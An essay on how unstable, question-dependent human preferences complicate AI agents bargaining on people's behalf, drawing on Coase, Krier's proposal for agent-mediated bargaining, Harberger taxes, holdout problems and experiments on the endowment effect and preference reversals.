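# Unstable preferences and the limits of preference aggregation for AI agents acting on people's behalf

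## What an agent must know to bargain for someone

An AI agent is software that acts for a person, called its principal, for instance by sending messages, making offers or spending money. To bargain, it needs to know what its principal wants and at what price. Economists have usually taken that knowledge for granted, but people's answers change over time and depend on how the question is worded and who already holds the right in dispute. For groups, preference aggregation, meaning any rule that turns several people's preferences into one decision, ranking or price, can produce contradictions even when each person's preferences are consistent.

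Suppose Nora practises the piano from eight to ten every evening, and Paul, who lives in the flat below, gets up at four for an early shift. Their agents try to settle the dispute by payment. Before Paul's agent can make an offer, it needs to know who is entitled to what, a price, the date at which that price holds, and how far it may commit him.

The entitlement is the legal starting position, here either a right to quiet or a right to play. It determines who pays whom and what happens if the talks fail. Without an entitlement, neither side has a right to sell. CORE Econ's *Solving the problem*, part of an economics textbook, gives the example of DuPont, which made Teflon in West Virginia from the early 1950s using a chemical called PFOA. The chemical polluted water that local farmers and residents used, but for many years only the company knew anything about its effects. Nobody had established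 a right to use PFOA or a right to water free of it, so no negotiation could start. The matter went to court instead, and in 2017 DuPont settled more than 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million.

The agent also needs a price. Paul's preference for a quiet evening over a musical one is only a comparison, so it tells the agent which outcome to seek but not how much money to offer or accept. The relevant amount depends on who holds the entitlement. If Nora has the right to play, the agent needs Paul's willingness to pay (WTP), the most he would give to get quiet. If Paul has the right to quiet, the agent needs his willingness to accept (WTA), the least he would take to give it up.

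The agent also needs to know which day's price to use, because Paul may say $15 an evening after a bad night and $5 at the end of a holiday, and an agreement with Nora will run for months. It needs authority to commit him too, since Nora has little reason to sign a deal that Paul can disown whenever he dislikes it. This problem grows as more people are involved. In a worked example from CORE Econ, fishermen bargain with banana growers whose pesticide pollutes their water, and each side needs a single person or body that can make agreements its members will abide by.

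### Settling a harm by payment

Nora's playing is what economists call an externality, a side effect of one person's activity that falls on somebody else and that the first person has no financial reason to count. The best-known argument for leaving such harms to private bargaining is that of the economist Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*. (Coase himself never used the word "externality", according to Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, because he thought it implied a need for state action.)

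In an 1879 English lawsuit that Coase discussed, a confectioner's machinery made so much noise that a doctor next door could not listen to his patients' chests. The court gave the doctor the right to stop it. Coase pointed out that the ruling need not determine whether the machinery ran. The doctor would waive his right for any sum larger than his loss, and the confectioner would pay that sum if the machinery earned him more. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid him to stop. Protecting the doctor hurts the confectioner and vice versa, so the task is to avoid the more serious harm. Coasean bargaining means settling a harm between private parties by payment, starting from a given entitlement.

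Suppose quiet is worth $15 an evening to Paul, and practicing the piano is worth $10 to Nora. If Nora has the right to play, Paul can offer her $12 to stop, and both gain. If Paul has the right to quiet, Nora will offer at most $10 and he will refuse. Nora doesn't play in either case, and the entitlement affects only who ends up richer. Economists later named this result the Coase theorem. It assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "very unrealistic" because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When those costs exceed the gain from a deal, the parties keep whatever rights the law gave them.

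The arithmetic also depends on a second assumption, which matters more here, that Paul's $15 and Nora's $10 existed before the talks began and did not change when the right changed hands. Coase's main illustration depends on the same assumption. A rancher's third steer destroys $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means turning down $3. Coase treats paying $3 and forgoing $3 as the same cost, so the herd is the same size under either rule.

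This is hard to dispute for crops that sell at a dollar a ton, because the size of the loss depends on a market price that neither party sets. Coase also counted changes in income in the doctor's case. But Paul's evening has no market price, and the only evidence that it is worth $15 is that Paul said so. Suppose he would pay at most $8 for quiet he lacks but would refuse anything under $15 to give up quiet he already has. Then the law does determine the outcome, because the music continues if Nora starts with the right and stops if Paul does.

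Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, says the Coase theorem takes preferences as "both static and given". He objects that granting a right to one party can change what the right is worth to both. Coase himself may not have made this assumption. Medema finds no specific behavioural assumption in the 1960 article beyond the idea that people take up opportunities for gain. Later economists added the other assumptions as they tried to turn Coase's argument into a theorem. The version Medema defends requires rational parties, costless bargaining, valuations that aren't limited by ability to pay, and preferences such that changes in wealth don't alter the outcome. "Rational" here excludes people who value a thing more because they own it.

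Medema also notes that costless bargaining has the odd consequence that every deal happens instantly. Paul's agent would not need a date on his price, because Paul would have no time to change his mind. Medema concludes that the theorem serves as a benchmark but fits no actual policy situation. That seems right, and it means that an agent in the real world has to deal with everything the benchmark leaves out.

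### Why an answer changes

Paul says $15 in January and $5 in June. At least five things could have caused the change, and an agent that cannot tell them apart will handle some cases badly.

Paul's circumstances may have changed. Perhaps he has moved to the day shift and no longer needs to be asleep by nine. This is the easy case, because he could have told the agent in January that quiet was worth $15 before an early shift and $5 otherwise. Such a preference is contingent, meaning that it depends on circumstances in a stable way that Paul can write down in advance. A contract can include it only if an outsider can check the condition, for example by looking at a shift roster. "When Paul is tired" would be too hard to verify. Coase remarked that describing the amount and kind of noise the parties will allow can take a long and complicated document.

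Paul may have learned something, for example that the boiler is most of what keeps him awake. A contract can provide for some discoveries, such as with a clause that reopens the price if a sound meter shows that the piano is barely audible in his bedroom. It cannot provide for facts or options that neither side has thought of. If Nora comes across a keyboard with headphones, Paul's old price may no longer matter much. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, observes that most formal models of rational action list every possibility at the outset and let preferences change only when beliefs do. It argues for a model in which unforeseen possibilities can change preferences too.

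Paul's taste may also have changed, so that after five months of hearing Schubert through the ceiling he has come to like it. Some economists would deny that tastes ever change. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. On this account, people use listening time and skill to produce "music appreciation", and each hour of listening adds to the skill. As their skill grows, they need less time to produce each unit of appreciation, so they consume more of it, though what they fundamentally want stays the same. Stigler and Becker did not claim to prove this. They defended it as the more useful assumption, arguing that attributing behaviour to a change in taste does not explain it. That is a fair argument about how to do economics, but it doesn't help the agent much. Whether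 Paul has acquired a taste or a skill, his price is now $5, and it would be strange to sign a contract that tied his price to the hours of Schubert he had overheard.

The difference may also be random noise. Asked on ten ordinary mornings, Paul might say $12, then $14, then $11, for no reason anyone could give. Averaging his answers helps because random errors tend to cancel out.

Averaging a person's answers does not help if they changed because the agent asked the question differently. For example, the agent may have asked in January what one quiet evening was worth to him and in June what he would pay for thirty, and his second answer was not thirty times the first. Or it may have first asked him to name a price and later to choose between a quiet evening and a cinema ticket. Repeating one form of the question a hundred times would give a very steady average, but another form might give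 a different average that is just as steady.

From here on, a person's preference is unstable if they give different answers to the same choice and no stated condition or new fact about the options explains the difference. This includes changes in taste, random noise and the effects of how the question is asked. None of these gives a contract anything to refer to. The parties can agree in advance which form of the question will count, but this only picks one of Paul's answers without establishing that it was the right one.

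### Preferences given or constructed

These cases reflect a disagreement about what the agent is looking for. *The Instability of Preferences* (Bronk and Beckert, 2022) summarises the default position in economics, which is that preferences come from outside the market, are consistent with one another, are revealed by past choices and do not depend on context. Economists usually also assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If all this holds for Paul, his preferences already determine the price, and his agent needs a good way to find it.

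In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic argues instead that the research best fits the view that people construct their preferences when asked. He borrows a story about three baseball umpires, in which one calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, Paul might already have a price, which he reports either with some error or exactly, or he might have no price until somebody asks, when he puts one together from whatever the question brings to mind. If people were reading their preferences off a "master list", switching to an equivalent description of the options or an equivalent method of asking should not change their answers, but in Slovic's review of the evidence, both do.

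The claim has limits. Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Paul presumably knows whether he likes coffee and what he will pay for a cup, because he has bought it many times, but he has never bought an evening of silence. The direction of his preference is also probably firmer than its size. He wants quiet before an early shift however anyone asks him, but the $15 could easily have been $9 or $20. This is awkward for an agent, because bargaining depends on how much he values the quiet.

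Bronk and Beckert reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that people form preferences more by dealing with one another than by answering questions, and that they do so under social norms that conflict and can't be measured on a single scale. Paul may think that neighbours should put up with each other, and also that he is entitled to his sleep. To convert both into dollars, he has to trade one off against the other. They think there is no uniquely rational way to do this, and Paul's choice may depend on whether people in his building see paying for quiet as sensible or insulting.

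If this is roughly right, better information cannot fully solve the agent's problem. A price that Paul knows and hides can become easier to discover, but if he has no price yet, the agent helps create one by asking. Slovic reports a similar worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who said that physicians help construct a patient's preference when they lay out the options, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple guidelines for how to do this.

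### Rules that fix an outcome

When answers keep changing, people generally rely on procedure. An ordering rule, such as the agenda of a residents' meeting, fixes the sequence in which rights, options or claims are settled. Residents might ban evening music if they vote on it first, but not if they have already approved paying for soundproofing. Coase's argument also contains an ordering rule, because the law has to assign a right before anyone can trade it. Order can matter a great deal in groups, which sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that the sequence of votes determines the winner. Sunstein lists this among the possible explanations of environmental law, which may reflect the order in which issues arose rather than a coherent judgement about the public good.

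A freezing rule sets which moment or record of a preference counts, whatever the person wants later. A postal ballot deadline works this way, since the vote still counts if the voter changes their mind the next morning. Paul's agent could record $15 on the first of January and treat it as his price until the end of the year. His preference would be no more stable, but later changes to it would no longer affect the deal.

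Coase wrote of the ways of dealing with harmful effects that "all solutions have costs", and the same is true of these rules. A rule's institutional cost is the burden of running it and living under it. Even a ballot deadline has several. Somebody has to administer it and hear complaints about late ballots, whoever picks the date gains some power over the result, and some voters are held to a choice they would no longer make.

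The last of these can fall on both sides of a bargain. Suppose Paul holds the right to quiet and his price stays frozen at $15. Nora would pay only up to $10 to play, so she does not play all summer, even though by June Paul would take $5 and a payment of $7 would leave both better off. Letting Paul revise his price whenever he likes would fix that, but then Nora could not count on any agreement with him.

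## A proposal to let personal AI agents price everyday disputes

A frozen price stops Nora and Paul from making deals that both would later welcome. That would matter less if their agents could renegotiate every evening at almost no cost. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposed roughly this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay written in a personal capacity. Like Coase, he thinks people seldom bargain over noise, fumes or parking because bargaining costs too much. Governments then use blunt rules, written by officials who can't know what each household cares about. Krier argues that payments could replace many of those rules if software agents made bargaining nearly free.

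### Paying, bidding and voting

Each person would have an agent that learns their wishes from conversations, settings and experience. It might learn that its principal tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car to work if that added less than ten minutes. In Krier's first example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route through residential streets. The residents' agents set a price for entering each street, based on how much diesel fumes bother the residents. The agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price. The truck's agent decides whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take another road. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the residents' agents drop the price, because the residents want her to get there.

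Residents can charge only if they hold a right to clean air. Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional rather than technical. He would begin with the rights in existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He also accepts that the starting rights can persist, since people often demand more to give up a right (WTA) than they would pay to get it (WTP). In a 2026 interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he suggested keeping an 11 p.m. noise curfew but using it as the time when the right changes hands. People who want quiet would pay for it before 11 p.m., and people who want noise would pay after that. Nora stops playing at 10 p.m., so Paul would have to pay for every quiet evening, however early he gets up. Krier also called cheap negotiation at scale "a big assumption" in the interview and said that not everything should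 become a transaction.

Bargaining gets harder when a deal needs many people's consent. If a developer needs every nearby homeowner to agree to an ugly building, one of them could block the deal by demanding an absurd price. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club in which each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Members who keep naming extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay an "option fee", a regular charge set as a percentage of the price they claim. A group that vetoes a project would also have to compensate people harmed by the veto, such as tenants who face higher rents.

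Krier would let willingness to pay decide commercial matters like delivery routes, but would give each person an equal vote on questions of community values. The choice of method can decide the result. Three households that each dislike fumes a little would vote unanimously to keep trucks out, yet all three might accept a few dollars to let one through. It is also hard to say which method suits which issue. Krier names neighbourhood character as a matter for voting, but the ugly building he uses to show how pricing would work is a dispute about neighbourhood character. He says that agents could switch methods according to the issue, but whoever wrote the rule for switching would gain a good deal of power over outcomes.

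Krier mostly wants prices and rules to change as preferences do. He writes that an agent's alignment "should follow the principal's own evolution", and he would let noise limits and kerb rules adjust as new bids come in, without waiting years for a council vote. But he also says markets need predictable rules, and that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy the incentive to invest. So he would let mutual agreement make basic property rights and contract enforcement harder to change, while noise and parking rules stayed open to negotiation. Agents could also price stability itself, much as options markets price volatility. (An option is a right to buy or sell later at a price agreed now, and it costs more when prices swing more.) Krier expects agents to settle into stable arrangements on most issues anyway, because renegotiating uses computing power, though with three or more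 parties, any deal they reach may leave some of them able to do better by making another.

### A quote that goes out of date

Krier gives no figures for the truck, so the ones here are illustrative. A detour would cost $6. Three households, A, B and C, ask $1, $1 and $2 to put up with the truck's fumes. The total is $4, so the truck drives through, which saves $2 after paying the households. Then A's child has an asthma attack, and A's price rises from $1 to $5. Driving through would now do $8 of harm to save $6, so the truck should take the detour.

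If A's agent posts the new price in time, the proposal works as Krier hopes. But suppose the truck has already accepted the $4 quote and drives through ten minutes after the attack. If the old quote sets the compensation, A receives $1 for something that now costs it $5 and ends up $4 worse off, while the truck still saves $2. If the new quote applies, the truck owes $8 and ends up $2 worse off than if it had taken the detour. In both cases the households and the truck together lose $2, and the rule about which quote counts decides only who bears the loss.

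Krier doesn't say which quote should count, but the choice affects how people behave next time. If households can raise a price after the truck has passed, trucks will avoid the street. If a quote stands until somebody withdraws it, A, the only party that knows about the attack, has a reason to update quickly. That seems the better rule for a single trip. But it is a freezing rule, and it hurts any household that has an emergency and more urgent things to do than adjust its settings. An agent with access to the child's medical data could post the change by itself, but A would lose privacy.

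A month's contract raises the stakes. Suppose the truck has bought twenty trips at $4 each and the attack comes after the tenth. A now stands to lose $4 on each of the remaining ten trips, or $40, and the truck stands to save $20. The agents can still bargain for A to pay the truck to stay away. The truck would want more than $2 a trip and A would pay up to $4, so at $3 a trip both do better than under the contract. The truck takes the detour, as it should, but A pays $30 for clean air that it was selling a few days earlier. Because the contract has moved the entitlement from A to the truck, the outcome now depends on A's willingness to pay rather than on the $5 it would have accepted. If A can't afford more than $1.50 a trip, the truck keeps coming.

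The parties could have agreed on a price for A of $1 a trip normally and $5 in the weeks after an attack. Or A could have charged for the risk, as Krier's comparison with options suggests. If there is a one-in-ten chance on any trip that A's cost will be $5 instead of $1, its average cost is $1.40. A could offer that as a firm price, and the truck would pay $4.40 on every trip. If prices could move, the truck would take the detour on one trip in ten. Each of those detours avoids a $2 loss, so flexibility is worth an average of 20 cents a trip to the two sides together. If the disruption from last-minute detours costs the truck more than that, a firm price is better for everyone.

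This is probably the most useful idea in the essay, but the calculation works only because both sides know the odds and A can't choose when its child falls ill. If A may cancel whenever its own stated price rises, A decides when the option pays, and the truck's agent can't tell whether the price rose because of an asthma attack, a bad mood or an attempt to get more money. The odds are also hard to estimate when a preference is unstable. A long record of A's quotes might give a rough estimate, at least until A realised that its quotes affected what it could charge.

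### Holding people to the price they name

Krier's option fee borrows from the Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. In the full version, owners declare what their property is worth, pay a regular tax on that amount, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. The tax discourages owners from overstating the value, and the duty to sell discourages them from understating it. Krier mentions only the tax, but a club member who enters a low figure similarly risks having to accept it.

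Suppose Ruth declares a price of $100 for her old bicycle. The next day she rides it to the coast, and afterwards she wouldn't part with it for less than $160. A buyer who values it at $120 can still take it for $100. Ruth is then $60 worse off and the buyer $20 better off, a combined loss of $40. If the buyer must also declare a price and chooses $120, Ruth can buy the bicycle back and end up only $20 poorer. Buying back is impossible if the property has been destroyed, as when a developer knocks down a house.

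Ruth could have protected herself by declaring $160 from the start. At a yearly tax of 5 per cent, she would pay $8 a year instead of $5, and the extra $3 would in effect insure her against changing her mind. Someone who always values their bicycle at $100 doesn't need this insurance, so the scheme costs more for people whose feelings about their possessions vary.

The tax does not reliably produce honest declarations either. Suppose Ruth declares a dollar more than the bicycle is worth to her. She pays five cents more in tax and gets an extra dollar if the bicycle sells. If the higher price puts a buyer off, she loses almost nothing, because she would only have received what the bicycle was worth to her. With a 20 per cent chance of a sale that year, the extra dollar brings in 20 cents on average, so she gains by overstating. With a 1 per cent chance, she gains by understating. An honest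 price is her best choice only when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at that price, and whoever sets the tax would have to know that chance for every kind of property.

A fee on high claims also falls on people who have good reasons for making them. If household A's child stays ill, A will ask for $5 every month while its neighbours ask for $1 and $2, and it will look just like one of the "chronic hyper-bidders" whom Krier wants to charge.

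### Whether club members should tell the truth

Krier says that honesty about your minimum is "the smartest move" in his bargaining club because overstating it may prevent a deal. Overstating it also doesn't raise your payment if the deal goes through, since everyone receives a common clearing price.

He is right about one kind of deal. Suppose a developer needs any two of three similar plots, and the owners' true minimums are $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. If all three claim honestly, the developer buys the two cheapest plots and pays each seller $30,000, the claim it rejected. Neither seller can raise that price by claiming more, and a claim above $30,000 would lose the sale. Each owner does best by claiming their true minimum, whatever the others claim.

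But Krier's developer needs every homeowner to agree, so there is no rejected claim to set the price. The truck likewise needs every household to agree. The original minimums were $1, $1 and $2. If each household receives what it claims, A can ask for $2.50 instead of $1. The total is then $5.50, so the truck still drives through and A makes an extra $1.50. But if all three households ask for $2.50, the total is $7.50 and the truck takes the detour, although driving through would have done only $4 of harm.

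Paying every household the same price doesn't solve the problem. All three have to consent, so each must be paid at least C's minimum of $2, which makes $6 in total and leaves the truck with no gain. If the detour cost $5, the truck would take it, again to avoid only $4 of harm. If the detour cost $10, C could claim $3 and raise every household's payment to that amount, including its own. The member with the highest claim sets the price, even though Krier designed the club to restrain that member.

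Economists know of a payment rule that makes honest claims the best choice in every case. Each household receives the most it could have claimed without turning the truck away, given what the others claimed. With a $6 detour, A and B receive $3 each and C receives $4. No household can raise its payment by changing its claim. But the payments add up to $10 and the detour costs the truck only $6, so somebody else would have to pay at least $4 for every trip.

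Faster agents don't help much here, because the difficulty comes from people's incentives. Kominers and Weyl (2010) write in *Concordance among Holdouts* that when a buyer needs every piece, fully respecting the rights of many sellers "eventually eliminates all trade". They would divide the proceeds by shares that the sellers can't influence, and add a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their actions impose on others. Under this scheme, sellers lose their absolute veto. In a 2011 version, Kominers and Weyl guarantee each seller at least the best estimate of their value that other people's information allows. This guarantee can fall well short for a seller whose value is unusually high. If the estimate for A came from its neighbours' figures of $1 and $2, A could be sure of only about $1.50 for fumes that cost it $5. *A Second-Best Mechanism for Land Assembly* instead protects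 owners' rights, keeps honesty worthwhile and needs no outside money, but it loses some deals that would have benefited everyone.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that automate jobs and so reduce the demand for one another's products. Even if negotiation were free, each firm would still gain by automating, whatever the others did.

### What the agent would have to know

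The truck example also assumes that A's agent knows whether A's figure is $1 or $5. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, pays more attention to this problem than Krier does. Like Krier, they expect agents to make bargaining much cheaper, but they treat the overall effect on people's welfare as an open question. An agent can go wrong because it misunderstands its principal, or because the principal cannot state their preferences fully or consistently. The risk grows with the number of things the principal cares about. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other features. An agent therefore also has to learn when to check with its principal before acting.

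Shahidi and colleagues hope that agents will help people discover what they want, for example by noticing that a buyer keeps choosing houses near parks. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on their chapter, Rothschild writes that when an agent gets someone's preferences wrong, the cause is often the person's own "imprecise, latent, or evolving understanding" of them. A post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem adds that people often learn what they want by seeing a result and objecting to it. A may not know how much the fumes bother it until trucks have passed for a week, so its early quotes are guesses. That is fine if a quote commits A for a day, but not if it covers a month of trips. And if A forms a price only when asked, its agent helps shape that price and therefore helps decide where the truck goes.

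Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what happens to a market when agents have only a partial description of what people want. They compare the problem to writing a contract, which can never cover everything. Some people will end up with the wrong purchases, much as if they had made the mistakes themselves. Prices may also stop reflecting what people want, which affects everybody. They show that prices stay accurate if the market is large and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. Three households are not a large market, and if they all use the same company's agent, the agent's errors may well go in the same direction. Suppose that after the asthma attack the agent underestimates each household's price by $1. The total comes to $5 instead of the true $8, so the truck drives through.

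Hadfield and Koh measure these errors against what the person really prefers. That makes sense for A, whose child is ill and whose costs are real. It is less clear what would count as an error if A had no settled figure and would have said $2 or $6 depending on how the agent asked.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is already putting public money into the technology. *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out its plan to build tools that let agents negotiate and make secure agreements, and uses Krier's delivery vehicle as an example. ARIA says the programme has nearly £50 million behind it. It thinks agents need to be capable, match their users' preferences and coordinate with other agents. It leaves the first two to industry and concentrates on coordination, where it thinks progress is possible even with "misaligned" agents. ARIA does ask whether an agent can help users "resolve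 inconsistencies" in what they want, but only in their security and privacy policies, and it expects to put most of its effort elsewhere.

The proposal's aims include developing credible commitments, which let an agent bind itself to a future action in a way others can verify. These could make the truck's $4 quote much easier to enforce, but they would not settle whether A should have to honour its $1 after the attack.

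### What small obstacles are good for

Making bargaining easier could also destroy information. In a comment that the Cosmos Institute published under Krier's essay, a reader objects that some transaction costs are useful, because people who overcome them show that they really want something. Somebody who spends an evening at a planning meeting probably cares about the plan. The commenter's own example is the job market, where AI has made it trivial to send tailored CVs in bulk. Shahidi and colleagues make much the same point, and expect platforms to start charging for actions such as posting so that they signal real interest again.

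Obstacles also filter out wishes that don't last. Paul may be furious about the piano at ten in the evening, but if he has to write a letter to complain, he may not bother the next morning. An agent that reports his price continuously will already have sent the price from ten o'clock, when he was angry.

The best reply is that a price can serve the same purpose as the obstacle. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated marketplace of customers and contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, and net welfare fell by 88 per cent. Adding a price, which let agents show the strength of a preference, recovered most of the loss. Krier's option fee would work similarly, because a claim that costs money to maintain is better evidence of a strong preference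 than a free one.

This is a good answer to the flood of messages, but it only partly answers the worry about preferences. Each simulated customer had fixed weights on six features of a contractor, so there was always a true preference for the price to reveal. Adding random noise to these preferences made little difference. A price also measures wealth as well as desire, since $5 means much less to a rich person than to a poor one, whereas an evening at a planning meeting takes three hours from either. Krier suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing credits to spend as they choose, which might narrow the gap. Even then, a charge would not distinguish a whim from an emergency. If changing a quote cost 50 cents, Paul's agent might stop passing on every burst of irritation, but A would also have to pay on the day of the asthma attack.

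## Why the same person names two different prices

People often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, even on the same afternoon and for something as ordinary as a coffee mug. Charging them for every change of quote might keep each price steady, but they would still have two prices. An agent that has learned one of these prices may have very little information about the other.

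### The mugs that hardly anyone traded

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave every other student in a Cornell University class of 44 a mug that sold for $6 at the bookstore. For each price on a list, students with mugs marked whether they would sell, and the others marked whether they would buy. The experimenters then worked out the price at which supply met demand. They ran four such markets and drew one at random to count, so the students could learn from earlier rounds but had a reason to take each one seriously.

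Experimenters gave mugs to 22 of 44 students, chosen by seat, and let the students trade. If owning a mug doesn't change what it is worth to someone, about 11 mugs should change hands, because about half of the 22 students who like the mugs most will start without one and should buy from the owners who like them least. The students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in the four markets. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

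The students had no trouble trading. Before trading mugs, they traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a different value for each student. They made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly as many as theory predicted. Bluffing also explains little of the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices. In another version, the experimenters drew the price at random, so nobody could raise it by asking for more. Sellers still wanted $5.75 and buyers offered $2.25.

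A further test added a group called choosers, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Owners faced the same choice, because they too would go home with either a mug or cash. But the median owner valued the mug at $7.12, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from reluctance to part with the mug, and very little from reluctance to spend money. People value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect.

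Kahneman and colleagues also let 35 pairs of students bargain for as long as they liked, under conditions close to those the Coase theorem assumes. In each pair, one student owned a ticket worth $3 to them and $5 to their partner, who owned a Swiss chocolate bar. Twenty-nine pairs traded the ticket. Because the chocolate bars were allocated at random, students should have sold 17 or 18 of them, but they sold only 7.

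People who hold goods for resale don't show the effect, and people who can easily buy a replacement shouldn't either. Kahneman and colleagues expect it when an owner uses the thing and can't readily replace it. They give a pleasant view as one example, and quiet at night seems similar.

### When one price says little about the other

If everybody asked $60 more to sell something than they would pay for it, an agent could learn either price and work out the other. The mug experiments can't show whether this would work, because each student was either a buyer or a seller. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked the same people for both prices, in surveys of 4,000 US adults whose pay depended on their answers. In one question, people owned a lottery ticket that was equally likely to pay 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing,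 and they could sell it. In another, much earlier or later in the survey, they had 10,000 points and could spend some of them on the same ticket.

On average, people would sell a ticket for 90 per cent of its expected value but pay only 68 per cent to buy it, which is the usual gap. But people's buying and selling prices were barely related. The correlation was about −0.1, which means that buying prices accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in selling prices. Thirty per cent of people would even pay more for a ticket than they would demand for it.

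Suppose three neighbours would pay $20, $40 and $60 a month for quiet, and their agents need to know how much each would accept to give it up. If selling prices are always $60 higher than buying prices, the agents can infer selling prices of $80, $100 and $120. If the two prices are uncorrelated, the best guess for all three is the average selling price, say $100. That guess would be good enough for estimating a whole city's total, but an agent needs the price of the one person it bargains for.

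Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Everyone priced two tickets, and people who asked a lot for one generally asked a lot for the other. An earlier version of the work, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017), also compared answers given six months apart. The correlation was 0.33 for selling prices and 0.34 for buying prices, which is modest but similar to that of other measures of how people feel about risk. So, at least for lottery tickets, an agent can predict a person's buying or selling price better from their answer to the same question six months ago than from their answer to the other question today.

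The correlation was higher in some groups, at 0.32 among people in the top 5 per cent on a short intelligence test and 0.16 in a student sample. It may also differ between physical goods and lottery tickets. Chapman and colleagues point out that someone with a food allergy would presumably pay little for that food and sell it for little. A neighbour who takes out her hearing aids at night would probably also name a low price for quiet, whether she was buying it or giving it up. Still, the researchers suspect that even for such goods the link is weaker than most people expect.

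### Settling the right before the price

Ann would want at least $100 a month to give up her quiet evenings, but would pay at most $40 a month to get them. Her neighbor Ben values playing his trumpet at $70 a month, whether he is buying or selling the right to play. If Ann holds the right to quiet, she refuses Ben's best offer of $70, and he doesn't play. He does play if he holds the right, because Ann would offer him at most $40 to stop.

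Hoffman and Spitzer, in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept*, describe a homeowner and a smelter in the same position, and conclude that bargaining no longer has a unique outcome for the law to copy. Adding up gains and losses doesn't settle who should hold the right either, because the result favors whichever arrangement is already in place. Moving the right from Ann to Ben costs her $100 and gives him $70, a net loss of $30. Moving it from Ben to Ann costs him $70 and gives her $40, also a net loss of $30.

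Ann's agent can leave her worse off if it uses the wrong figure. Suppose she holds the right and would want $100 a month to give it up, but the agent has only learned that she would pay $40. It might accept $55 from Ben, leaving her $45 a month worse off by her own reckoning. If Ben holds the right and the agent knows only the $100 figure, it might pay him $85 for quiet that is worth at most $40 to her, which is again a $45 loss. If the agent used the midpoint, $70, its figure would be wrong by $30 in both cases.

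The obvious remedy is to settle the entitlement first and then use the price that matches it. If Ann has the right, her agent uses the least she would accept to give it up. If she doesn't, it uses the most she would pay to get it. This rule is easy for the agents to apply and always gives a definite answer.

The drawback is that people will fight over who gets the entitlement instead. Neighbours in Coase's account would fight over it too, since it decides who pays whom, but the loser could still buy the outcome they wanted if they valued it more than the winner did. Here the ruling decides whether Ben plays, and no later payment will reverse it. This is why Krier accepts that starting rights can persist. Ben would give up to $70 a month to win the ruling. Ann would give up to $40 if she sees quiet as something to gain, but up to $100 if she sees herself as defending it. Together they could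 spend more on lawyers than the right is worth to either. Whoever can't afford a long dispute is likely to lose it, and a court or council has to pay to hear it.

People also may not feel that they own what the law says they own. Kahneman and colleagues note that people measure losses against informal arrangements they expect to continue, as well as against legal rights. After ten years of silence, Ann may experience a ruling for Ben as a loss, and she may then pay more than $40 to get her evenings back. Her agent should therefore ask her again after the ruling rather than rely on her answer to a hypothetical question. Both neighbours also have a reason to establish a habit before the hearing, so Ben might start practising much more.

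### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

An agent that knows who holds the right must still choose how to ask about value. It can ask its principal to price each option, or offer two options and see which one the principal picks. If people had fixed values, the two methods would rank the options in the same order.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the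 long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, likewise trace most reversals to people overpricing long shots. People overprice more when they are selling than when they are buying. Students naming selling prices asked on average $3.56 more than the long shots were worth. Another group, who named the most they would pay, offered about 4 cents less than the bets were worth and reversed their preferences less often.

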